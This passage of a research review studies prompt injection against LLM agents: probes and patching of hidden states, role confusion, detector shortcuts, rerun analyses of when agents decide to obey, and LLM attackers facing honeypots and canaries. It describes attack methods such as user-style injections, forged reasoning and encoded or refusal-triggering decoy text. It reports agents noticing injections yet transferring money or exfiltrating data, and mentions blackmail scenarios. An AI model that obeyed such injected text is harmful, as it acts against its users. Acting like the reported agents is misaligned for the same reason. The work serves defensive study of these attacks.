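Replacing a hidden state could change a model's behaviour by disrupting the model or by importing content from a different prompt. To check for this, Wen and colleagues used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. At layer 24, inserting the average hidden state from resistant runs raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%. The average from compliant runs left it at 54%, and random noise of the same size lowered it to 15%, so the effect was specific to states associated with resistance. However, the decision may not arise at layer 24. Replacing the output of either of that layer's two main components flipped only 21% of cases, which suggests that most of the relevant information had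 built up in earlier layers.

Most of these attacks were direct injections, and the results are weaker for the cases that matter most for agents. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the flip rate peaked at about 12%. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, an average from similar documents did no better than random noise, although an average from direct attacks flipped 95.5% of 44 cases. The peak in Qwen3-4B fell to 21% with reasoning switched on. In agent tasks with Mistral-7B, a probe detected the injection perfectly from the first layer, but patching a single token did no better than noise at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision may be spread over many generated tokens.

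Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did find a large effect in agent runs. They paired AgentDojo runs that shared a user task but ended differently, and swapped hidden states between them. Inserting a state from a hijacked run at layer 20 raised the attack success rate in previously resistant runs to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. The reverse swap lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. But a complete hidden state carries everything that differs between two runs, possibly including a tool call the model is about to write, so the swap may have transferred the planned action itself. This result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one.

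### Role confusion

An agent might register an injected command and obey it because it mistakes the command for the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that many injections work this way. The program around a model uses tags to mark each stretch of the context as system instructions, user text, the model's reasoning, its reply or tool output. Developers train models to obey user text and to treat tool output as information, but Ye and colleagues propose that models still judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

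To test this, the researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of role tag and trained probes to tell the roles apart. Since the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a real conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the probes identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with a probability of 85% when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the tags marked everything as user text. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, text written in the style of a user still scored 76% to 88% as user text when the tags marked it as tool output.

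The scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. These scores come from hidden states that exist before the model generates anything. In a separate test, forged text imitating a model's own reasoning led to harmful answers 61% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when the researchers rephrased the text to keep its argument but remove the style.

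Role confusion would explain how a strong exposure signal can coexist with obedience, since a model could represent a command in a tool result without representing it as a stranger's. Some of Dong and colleagues' findings fit this idea. They wrote 128 candidate descriptions of what their probes might detect, and measured how closely each model's agreement with a description correlated with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. The description that a prompt-injection risk is present ranked first for none of the eight models, and 87th for Gemma-4-31B. These are correlations, but they suggest that the signal may sometimes reflect the presence of an instruction more than the presence of an attack.

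The evidence that role confusion causes models to follow injections is still incomplete. The different framings in the file-upload test could have changed how persuasive the command was as well as how much it resembled user text. Ye and colleagues found that the score still predicted success among framings that claimed to come from the user, which makes this alternative less likely but doesn't rule it out. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a study of defences that edit hidden states, found that the role signal was causally linked to following injections in one model but not in another. Role confusion is a good candidate explanation for some models but may not apply to all of them.

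Models also register whether a command is meant to be carried out. Yu and colleagues gave two models the same command either as something to carry out or as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. Probes could tell the two uses apart with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.918, even when quotation marks were paired with the opposite use from the one in training. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. However, the user's message in this experiment made the intended use clear, whereas a model that reads an injection in a tool result has to infer the command's status from the tags and style.

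### Dataset shortcuts

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may have little to do with the malicious content, so a high AUROC doesn't by itself show that the model recognises the attack.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested a probe on a model that reads screenshots of web pages. The probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It did equally well when gibberish of the same length replaced the banner's text, and it could not tell the malicious banners from the gibberish (0.489). It was somewhat better at separating malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), so it may have picked up some meaning. The test covered only 20 runs on one model.

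Dong and colleagues replied that this problem shrinks with more training data, since the gap between training and test scores narrowed as they added examples. That comparison can detect reliance on quirks of the training set, but not on shortcuts that the training and test data share.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) repeated Dong and colleagues' method on six open models. AgentDojo's injections tend to arrive at predictable points in a run, and they make tool results longer. A classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

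They then compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the injection, and with harmless text in its place. They also trained new probes with such examples among the negatives. The table gives medians over the six models, for applications the probes had seen in training.

| | Standard probe | Probe with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the same moment without an injection | 80% | 17% |
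| Flags a harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Flags a harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |
| Flags the attack in plain text, without its format | 98% | 96% |
| AUROC, attack against the same moment without it | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The standard probe raises far more false alarms than its near-perfect AUROC in the usual test would suggest. The last row shows that hidden states contain information about the injection itself, and that standard probes pick up part of it. In applications new to the probes, the matched examples improved this ranking less, raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92.

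Even a fairly measured AUROC of 0.98 doesn't show that the model has drawn any conclusion. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the latest tool result, and it distinguished AgentDojo's attacks from the matching clean moments about as well as their probe did, or better. The text itself contains the information needed to tell them apart, so any hidden state that preserves enough of the text will contain it too.

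This also affects the evidence for the gap that Dong and colleagues describe. They chose their 634 turns partly because the probe's probability was above 0.5, the threshold at which Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged 80% of comparable moments with no injection. If Dong and colleagues' probes behave similarly, a detection is poor evidence that the model had registered that particular injection. In some of the 196 turns without deliberation, the agent may therefore have failed to notice anything. The 298 turns with recognition but no reaction are stronger evidence, because the model wrote the recognition down.

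### Signals that a model does not use

A signal can be real and specific to the attack without affecting the model's behaviour. Russinovich tested for this by editing hidden states along candidate directions. A direction passed if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injections and, where there was room for an increase, adding it made the model follow more. Most candidates failed. Two directions separated attacks cleanly from other text but did not steer the model.

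The same direction can affect a model's choices at some layers but not at others. Yu and colleagues estimated a direction that separated commands to carry out from commands to treat as data, then swapped only that component between prompts that called for different tools. The swap never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22, where swapping everything except that component changed the choice in 4% to 7%. Both prompts were genuine requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic, so the direction presumably encodes more than the difference between an instruction and data.

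The gap between internal signal and behaviour also appears in medicine. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model detected 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. The paper calculates a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action by subtracting the detection rate from the AUROC, which measures ranking, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

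When a model reads some injections, its internal state may not yet show whether it will follow them. Russinovich studied injections that leave the agent's tool call in place and change one value in it, such as the recipient of a payment. Probes could detect the model's decision as it wrote the value, but not at the earlier points he examined. A probe might still detect that the agent had read an injection without showing whether the payment would go to the wrong recipient.

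### Encoded payloads

None of these studies read hidden states while an agent met an encoded injection, decoded it and decided what to do. In the closest result, Wen and colleagues' detector at layer 24 caught all the attacks they had disguised in five ways, including Base64. A detector at the first layer caught only 13.3% of attacks in which digits replaced some of the letters. This is some evidence that later layers represent the meaning of a lightly disguised attack. But a block of Base64 is unusual in a question to a customer service assistant, and the harmless queries in the comparison had attack-like vocabulary, so the detector might have flagged harmless Base64 as well.

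If a payload is strongly encrypted, a probe could respond only to the ciphertext and the text around it until a script decrypts the payload. Once the script has returned the plaintext, a probe might detect the payload before the agent's next output. If the model decodes a simple cipher in its own reasoning or reply, the plaintext may first appear after the point where Dong and colleagues took their readings. A probe at that point could detect the payload's meaning only if the model had already worked it out internally.

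Role confusion implies a different prediction about decoded text than Adversa's idea that agents put extra trust in their own code output. If style matters more than tags, an instruction that sounds like the user should look like user text to the model whether it comes from a web page or a script. Researchers could test this by comparing the same instruction's role scores in both places.

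## When the decision to follow an injection is made

Before an agent writes anything, its hidden states can show that it has read an injection, but they predict less reliably whether it will obey, possibly because the outcome is still undecided at that point. Jia and colleagues tested this by rerunning agents several times from the moment they read an injection. The same outcome in every rerun means it was already fixed when the agent read the text, while a mix of obeying and resisting means that something the agent wrote afterwards made the difference.

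### Rerunning an agent from the moment of exposure

The researchers first ran Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo with its reasoning switched off and kept the runs in which it read an injection. They took the agent's state from each run at the moment it read the injection, which gave about 520 states across the four sets of tasks.

The researchers rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded tool calls in the simulated environment and checking that the resulting prompt matched the original byte for byte. Every rerun of a state began with the same text and simulated accounts. The agent then continued on its own until the run ended, with the environment carrying out its tool calls. Reruns of the same state can differ because a language model picks each token partly at random.

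Eight reruns were drawn from each state without reasoning, and usually four with it. A rerun counted as compliance if the agent made a call that changed something and contained one of the attacker's identifiers, such as an account number. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

### The read-time share

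Let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies when it continues from state s, and let ȳ be the compliance rate over all states. Each outcome is either 1 (complied) or 0 (resisted), so the total variance is ȳ(1−ȳ), which splits into two parts:

ȳ(1−ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1−p(s))]

The first part comes from differences between states, and the second from differences between reruns of the same state. The read-time share is the first part as a fraction of the total:

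V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1−ȳ))

Suppose three invented agents each read the same four injected pages.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Compliance rate | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| Agent B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Agent C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For agent B, the four probabilities differ from the average by 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. The mean of the squared differences is 0.125, and dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives V = 0.5. All three agents have the same attack success rate, but the page fully determines whether agent A follows the injection and has no effect on whether agent C does.

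Researchers can only estimate p(s) from reruns, and a few reruns give only a rough estimate. With four reruns from each of many states, agent C would seem to obey more often on some pages than others by chance alone, and an uncorrected calculation would give a V of about 0.25 when the true value is 0. Jia and colleagues correct for this error.

A detector that uses only the text and hidden states at the moment of reading can explain at most the share V of the variation in outcomes. All reruns of a state start from the same text and hidden states, so the detector must give every rerun the same score.

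The remaining share, 1 − V, does not necessarily reflect careful deliberation, because an agent that reasons about an instruction for a thousand words could have the same V as one that acts erratically.

### Reasoning leaves more of the outcome open

The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on the same states. Each arrow goes from reasoning off to reasoning on. A state is mixed if its reruns did not all end the same way.

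| Tasks | Compliance rate | Mixed states | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 60% → 38% | 7% → 26% | 0.91 → 0.66 |
| Messaging | 78% → 67% | 13% → 40% | 0.79 → 0.47 |
| Office work | 8% → 6% | 2% → 10% | 0.88 → 0.46 |
| Travel | 49% → 44% | 9% → 59% | 0.90 → 0.35 |
| All four | 42% → 32% | 7% → 28% | 0.91 → 0.62 |

When the agent did not reason, 91% of the variation was already fixed when it read the injection, so a single run usually predicted the others. On banking states where the original run had complied, the reruns complied 97% of the time on average, compared with 6% on the other states.

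With reasoning, V fell to 0.62. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.22 to 0.38, and AgentDojo's stricter official check gives a similar fall, from 0.89 to 0.57. The combined 0.62 is higher than the figure for three of the four sets of tasks because the agent obeys injections far more often on messaging tasks than on office work, and that difference counts as variation between states. Within one kind of task, reading the injection usually settled less of the agent's decision than 0.62 suggests.

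The drop in V appears to come mostly from reasoning rather than from the different random sampling settings that Qwen's developers recommend for the two modes. On banking tasks, switching reasoning on with the settings held fixed lowered V by 0.24, while changing only the settings moved it by 0.01. Reasoning also changed which states were dangerous. Compliance probabilities in the two modes correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the settings differed.

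The size of the effect depended on how the attacker worded the injection. On banking tasks, V fell by 0.25 when the injection posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to disregard its earlier instructions. The agent reasoned for about the same length in both cases, so longer output alone cannot explain the difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that an injection posing as the user gives the agent more to weigh up because it then has two requests that both seem legitimate, but they did not test this directly.

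### No early warning in the context

In 29% of the banking runs where Qwen3-8B followed the injection with its reasoning off, it acted in the same step in which it read the injection. The order of the prompt helps explain this. Tool descriptions normally come near the beginning and the newest tool result near the end, so in the median banking run the injection ended 96% of the way through the context. The agent starts writing its next action almost immediately afterwards.

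Jia and colleagues also tried an unusual order, with the tool descriptions after the newest tool result. The share of complying banking runs that acted in the same step fell to 7%, and the attack success rate across all attacked banking runs fell from 48% to 29%. A probe given only the first 30% of the context could predict compliance almost as well as one given all of it, whereas in the normal order the probe needed the whole context. Testing agents with the unusual order would therefore make compliance seem predictable earlier than it is in ordinary agents, and would make the agents look safer.

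### How the outcome settles during the reasoning

To find out when the rest of the outcome is settled, the researchers applied the same resampling method within the reasoning. They took the runs from mixed states, cut each run's reasoning after a fraction f of its length, and had the agent continue from the cut four times. *Thought Branches* (2025) justifies this kind of resampling on the grounds that a single chain of reasoning is a poor basis for causal conclusions, since the model could have written many others from the same prompt.

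For each run b, q_b(f) is the share of continuations that comply. The determined share is

D(f) = Σₛ Var[q_b(f)] / Σₛ p(s)(1−p(s))

The numerator measures how far the runs of each state have diverged by that point, and the denominator is all the variation that remained after the agent read the injection. D is 0 before the agent has written anything and 1 if the text so far determines every outcome.

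| | 30% of the reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, messaging | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

These values are uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Adding the read-time share gives the proportion of all variation that has been settled. For Qwen3-8B on banking tasks, V is 0.66, which leaves 0.34 open. After 30% of the reasoning, the total is

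0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 = 0.78

It rises to about 0.84 halfway through and 0.87 after 70%.

If the agent complies half the time from a given state, a D of 0.36 could mean that every run has moved from even odds to 80:20, one way or the other, or that 36% of the runs are completely settled and the rest are still at even odds. D is an average, so a gradual rise doesn't show that individual runs settle gradually. Runs that each settle suddenly, but at different points, would produce the same curve.

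Sudden decisions are plausible. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each possible answer as models reasoned through a range of tasks. The models usually moved abruptly from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within one step and well before the reasoning ended. This measure is close to the answer a model would give if it had to stop now, whereas D measures the answer it can be expected to reach if it carries on, a distinction drawn in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026). An agent that leans towards obeying at the halfway point may still be likely to resist by the end.

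The timing also seems to vary with the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can choose to abstain from acting. A probe for the decision did no better than a text-only classifier until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.976 at the end, but by then the model may have already written down its conclusion, so the high score is weak evidence of when it made the choice.

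### Whether hidden states reveal the decision earlier

Other work suggests that models decide before they reason. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from hidden states whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the direction associated with the decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model often then justified the new choice in its reasoning.

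This is compatible with the reruns. A probe can do well across many different prompts by learning which ones usually lead to a tool call, and most of Qwen3-8B's variation was also fixed by the time it had read the prompt, even with reasoning on. But such a probe cannot tell apart two reruns of the same state, because their hidden states are identical until the agent starts writing. After that, the reruns differ only in the tokens the model happened to sample and what follows from them. The difference must therefore lie in the written text, although the reasons given there need not be the real ones.

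Jia and colleagues found no evidence that hidden states reveal where a run is heading before a reader could tell from the words, contrary to what they had predicted before the experiment. They trained probes on the first 20% of the reasoning, subtracted each state's average so that only differences between its reruns counted, and compared the probes with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Across five settings, the probes' AUROC was between 0.07 lower and 0.03 higher than the classifier's, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only a few dozen mixed states per setting, the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

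### Reasoning can raise or lower compliance

Reasoning can give an agent a chance to reconsider, but it does not always make the agent safer. Jia and colleagues found that it made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B safer but two other models less safe. On the same banking states, reasoning raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small model from Nvidia, complied with injections from 6% to 51%.

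Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without reasoning and found that reasoning more than halved the success rate of prompt injection attacks in coding tasks but nearly doubled it in a web browser. The results appear in the July 2026 system card for the newer Claude Opus 5. In these tests, attackers had many attempts and Anthropic had turned off its extra safeguards.

| Model | Setting | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
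|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four AgentDojo sets | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and messaging | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and messaging | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Operating a computer | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | 17.8% | 31.5% |

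The first five rows come from Jia and colleagues and the last three from Anthropic. The attacks differ, so the useful comparison is within each row. Claude Opus 5's results in the two modes differed by at most one percentage point in all three settings.

The model family also doesn't determine whether reasoning raises or lowers the attack success rate. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), reasoning raised the rate against Qwen-Flash in seven of eight comparisons on AgentDojo. With one kind of attack, the rate on banking tasks rose from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected instructions but not at detecting them. If so, some models that look safe without reasoning may just be failing at the attacker's task. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for Opus 4.8 in coding,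 where reasoning clearly helped, so how much reasoning improves each ability probably depends on the task as well as the model.

This comparison isn't possible for some newer models because their reasoning can't be switched off. Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model is available only with reasoning switched on. For such a model, a developer could instead use reruns to measure how much the outcome still varies after the model has read the injection.

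### Noticing is not deciding

An agent's reasoning can mention an injection long before the agent acts. In the mixed banking states, most of the runs that complied discussed the injection early on, and so did nearly half of those that resisted. Early reasoning therefore showed whether the agent had noticed the injection, but not whether it would obey. The higher rate among complying runs makes sense, since an agent that is going to follow an instruction usually has to think about how.

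An agent can also discuss an injection without recognising it as an attack. In one run, the agent mistook the injected instruction for a note from the user and wavered between following it and doing the original task. Its reasoning still looked undecided at the halfway point, but the run and all four continuations redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. In another run, the agent noticed that the account number was different and considered whether it was a typo.

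In a stranger case, an injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had looked for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. It had not mentioned a password or the injected text. The run and all four continuations then changed the password. Someone searching the logs for signs that the agent suspected a test would find this run, but the agent was suspicious of the user's message and had not identified the attack.

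SmolLM3-3B, a very small model from Hugging Face, gave the clearest example of an agent noticing an injected request and then complying. It stated that the request had nothing to do with its task, then transferred money to the attacker in its next call. SmolLM3's behaviour was erratic in general, with a V of 0.25 whether or not it reasoned, so the transfer may reflect a weak link between its reasoning and its actions more than a decision to obey.

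Even when a remark in an agent's reasoning is consistent with its action, the remark may not have caused the action. *Thought Branches* used resampling to study simulated scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether the models did so, although a reader might have taken them for the motive. A warning in an agent's reasoning could also have little effect on its action, and only resampling with and without the warning would show whether it does.

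When an agent resists an injection without recognising it, the protection may be fragile. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes incidental bypass, in which the agent ignores the instruction only because it doesn't fit its task. An attacker can remove that reason by making the request fit the task.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a signal of an injection helps more when the model connects it to its next action. They looked for descriptions that matched their probes' signals in eight models. In the three with the lowest attack success rates, the best match described how injected instructions influenced what the model was about to do. Attacks succeeded against those three 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Eight models are too few to establish this, and the three also differ from the rest in other ways, including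 size in two cases.

### Which agents and injections the results cover

All the rerun results come from AgentDojo, most of them from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-v4-flash, which complied in one of 120 reruns. V isn't useful for an agent that almost never obeys, because there is hardly any variation to split. Testing whether stronger models' decisions also move into the reasoning would require harder attacks, such as those that worked on Opus 4.8.

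Nearly all the agents started from states that Qwen3-8B had reached without reasoning. An agent that reasons from the beginning might have taken a different route or never opened the page with the injection. Continuing from another agent's history may also make behaviour less consistent, which would lower V.

The figures for D rest on 32 to 39 mixed states per setting. The researchers cut only the reasoning in the step where the agent read the injection. On messaging tasks the agent often complied a few steps later, so part of the decision may have formed after the last cut. The fractions are also known only once the reasoning has finished, so a monitor that tries to step in during this interval cannot determine whether the agent is 30% or 70% of the way through.

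The injections were also all readable without decoding. If an injection were encoded, rerunning the agent from the moment of exposure would count its choice to decode the text as part of what happened after exposure. Also rerunning the agent from the moment the plaintext appears would separate that choice from the decision to obey.

### What a single run hides

Most benchmarks run each case once. How far that result can be trusted follows from V and the compliance rate. The probability that two runs from the same state end the same way is

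agreement = 1 − 2(1−V)ȳ(1−ȳ)

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on travel tasks, this gives an agreement of 1 − 2 × 0.65 × 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.68, the same value Jia and colleagues measured. Without reasoning, agreement on the same tasks was 0.95. Nemotron with reasoning was the least consistent agent, with a rerun contradicting the first result 35% of the time.

The overall attack success rate is much steadier because the noise in individual cases averages out. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, which is still enough to hide a small effect. Reasoning lowered compliance on travel tasks by 4.6 points, but a comparison based on one run per case would get the direction of the effect wrong 14% of the time.

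A stable average also does not show how the risk is distributed. Suppose two agents each obey injections 32% of the time. The first always obeys in 32% of situations and never in the others, while the second has a 32% chance of obeying in every situation. An attacker who tries ten times in each situation succeeds in 32% of them against the first agent and about 98% against the second. Real agents fall somewhere in between. On a benchmark that Anthropic uses, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 15-attempt figure would be about 38%. The successes must therefore cluster in particular scenarios, but a persistent attacker still succeeds much more often than the single-attempt rate suggests.

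Agents are often inconsistent on ordinary tasks too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software problems, and scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall score hardly changed over five runs, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of its combinations of settings finished the task in only some of their runs. An agent that operates a computer was more consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), with identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. But it scored about 91% overall, and tasks that an agent nearly always completes leave little room for variation.

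Repeating each case gives a more reliable result, and the number of runs needed depends on the agent and the task. For the majority result to have a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 runs per case on banking tasks, 7 on messaging and 11 on travel. Nemotron needed 17. A single log in which an agent spots an injection and stops is therefore weak evidence that it would stop again, especially on travel tasks, where 59% of Qwen3-8B's states were mixed.

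## Agents that say they see a trap and proceed anyway

An agent can recognise a trap well before it acts without changing what it does. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) had language models play attackers in their study *Honeyquest for LLMs*, described in *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper by the security company Horizon3.ai. An attacker who spots a trap has a reason to back off, but when a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time.

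### What Honeyquest asked the models to do

Honeyquest began as a test for human hackers. Prinos and colleagues gave 21 models the same 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs. Some lines in the snapshots were harmless, some showed real weaknesses and some were planted traps. Each model had to mark the lines that looked worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps (hrbrmstr, 2026, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, blog post). The models answered in a single turn, without tools or memory.

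The models marked traps for attack in 78.5% of encounters, compared with 37% for 47 professional human attackers who had taken the same test. However, the models were only marking lines, not acting on them, and a wrong mark had no consequences for them. An attacker who touches a honeypot in a live network may lose access. Claude Opus 4.7 commented that a very old version number might be a honeypot but was worth probing, which is sensible if probing carries no risk. The models also marked real weaknesses more often than the humans did (77.6% against 44%). Their rate was 1.8 times the human rate for real weaknesses and 2.1 times for traps, so much of the gap on traps could come from the models marking more lines of every kind.

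It is also unclear how often the models attacked the same thing they had suspected. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines canaries, then marked a third line that it took for a real server but that was also a trap. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recognise a trap, stating that nothing in the snapshot looked like deliberate bait before attacking it. According to Prinos and colleagues, Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning. The task told every model to look for traps, so a measure that counted any mention of one would be high even for a model that suspected the wrong lines.

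Prinos and colleagues conclude that recognition and avoidance are essentially unrelated, because the rank correlation between them was +0.08 (p = 0.73). That p-value is consistent with 21 data points, one for each model. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5. A correlation across models also can't show whether a given model is less likely to attack the particular lines it suspects, and the 73.4% figure is more useful for that. If it covers the same kind of encounter as the overall 78.5%, suspicion went with a slightly lower attack rate, so its effect was weak but perhaps not zero.

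### Decoys beside a real weakness

Ghifiardi tested agents that could send real requests to a small laboratory server. In the first experiment, a debugging page leaked a genuine key, and the decoys, including a backup file with a canary credential, were elsewhere on the server. A model with 9.7 billion parameters read the genuine key and exported the protected records in six requests. It touched no decoys in the two sessions that had them.

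Nothing suggests that the agent recognised the decoys. It had a working key and no reason to look further. Avoiding traps is therefore poor evidence that an agent can identify them, unless it had to pass one to reach its goal.

Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a canary credential in its place. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session it tried a different credential, which the server rejected. The model ran with reasoning switched off, so the experiment measures how often it used the planted credential but can't show whether it ignored a suspicion.

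A third set of 20 sessions had neither the leak nor the canary. The agent stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the 40 without it, so all the measured prevention came from closing the leak. The canary let the server identify the attacking client and revoke its access. The task told the agent which pages to check, and both models were small, so these rates may not hold for a strong attacker exploring an unfamiliar network.

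### Warnings that change what an attacker does

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, found that beliefs about traps had much larger effects. In *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), it had seven models attack a cloud account with real vulnerabilities and tried nine ways of misleading them. One was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. Across four of the models, the report cut the runs that reached any objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early.

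Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a provider block, so safety filters do not explain the fall. However, the published result for the fake report alone covers only four of the seven models, and those four may be the easiest to deceive. When Tracebit used all nine techniques together, none of the four reached an objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra still did in 8 of 10.

Other experiments suggest that knowing about traps changes how attackers behave. hrbrmstr reports an earlier Tracebit study in which telling agents, including Opus 4.7, that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. *Rouxii* (2026), apparently the source of the result on identifying honeypots that *Say Shibboleth* cites, compared the same models with and without a prompt about deception. It concludes that how well deception works on an AI attacker depends sharply on what the attacker knows about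 the deception.

These results conflict with Honeyquest's, and the Honeyquest researchers have called for work to find out why. One possible reason is that the Honeyquest models had only their own guesses, while a document or a prompt told Tracebit's agents about the traps. Another is that an agent in a live attack has limited time and other targets, so it gains something by avoiding a suspected trap. The fake report worked only because the agents believed text they had found on the system they were attacking, and prompt injection exploits the same weakness.

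The text in a decoy can also stop an agent that hasn't recognised the decoy. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested decoy secrets containing a short text on a subject that triggers safety mechanisms. Once the attacking agent reads the secret, the model may refuse to continue or the provider's filter may end the session.

| Share of runs | No decoy | Decoy with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
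| Agent completed any attack | 91% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access | 93% | 0% |

The first two rows are averages over five models, and the experiment had 152 runs in total. Tracebit did not test the same decoy without the text, so the comparison includes any effect an ordinary decoy might have had. That effect was probably small, since agents in the later study reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary canaries in place.

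In Tracebit's early tests on models that readily decode Base64, the text still worked in about 90% of cases when encoded that way. An attacker could use the same technique to interrupt a legitimate agent. Tracebit notes that malware authors have already planted text designed to make AI security tools refuse to analyse their programs.

### Flagging an injection and then obeying it

An injection targets the agent itself, and obeying an instruction after calling it an attack is harder to defend than probing a possible honeypot. The blog post *pwning sonnet with data science* describes a small test in which the agent had to fetch and summarise an article, but the server returned only instructions to read a private file and send its contents away. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, followed them in 4 of 10 runs. In several runs it identified the text as a suspected injection but still complied.

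Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten runs, each time after a single fetch. With ten runs per model, the older model's true failure rate could be from about 17% to 69%, and the newer one's could be as high as 28%. The attack was also unusually easy to notice, because the page had no article.

Sonnet 4.6 did much worse with a harmless lure. It was asked to fetch five articles, which linked to further, made-up pages. In all five runs it followed these links without remarking on them, making 29 fetches on average. In another version, the pages from the fifteenth fetch onwards contained code that would have sent out private settings. The agent flagged the code and refused to execute it in every run, but it kept following the links and averaged 18.8 fetches.

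The agent also followed the links in all five runs when they were encoded in Base64, making up to 42 fetches in one case. In three runs it decoded the links without a tool.

*INFUSE* is a much larger study, with 19 models and 26,220 attacked runs without added defences. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, as judged by a language model, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. In roughly 80% of runs, the agent neither followed the injection nor refused. Some of these agents may have noticed the attack and continued their task without saying so, so the low refusal rate doesn't show that recognition is equally rare.

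A refusal also does not always mean that the agent has recognised an attack. In some runs the agent believed a planted rule that forbade the user's task and stopped, which may be what the attacker wanted. The researchers reviewed 14 runs in which the agent explicitly recognised the injection, 13 of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none completed the user's task. Recognition may have had little to do with this, because many of Sonnet's runs ended when they reached a spending limit.

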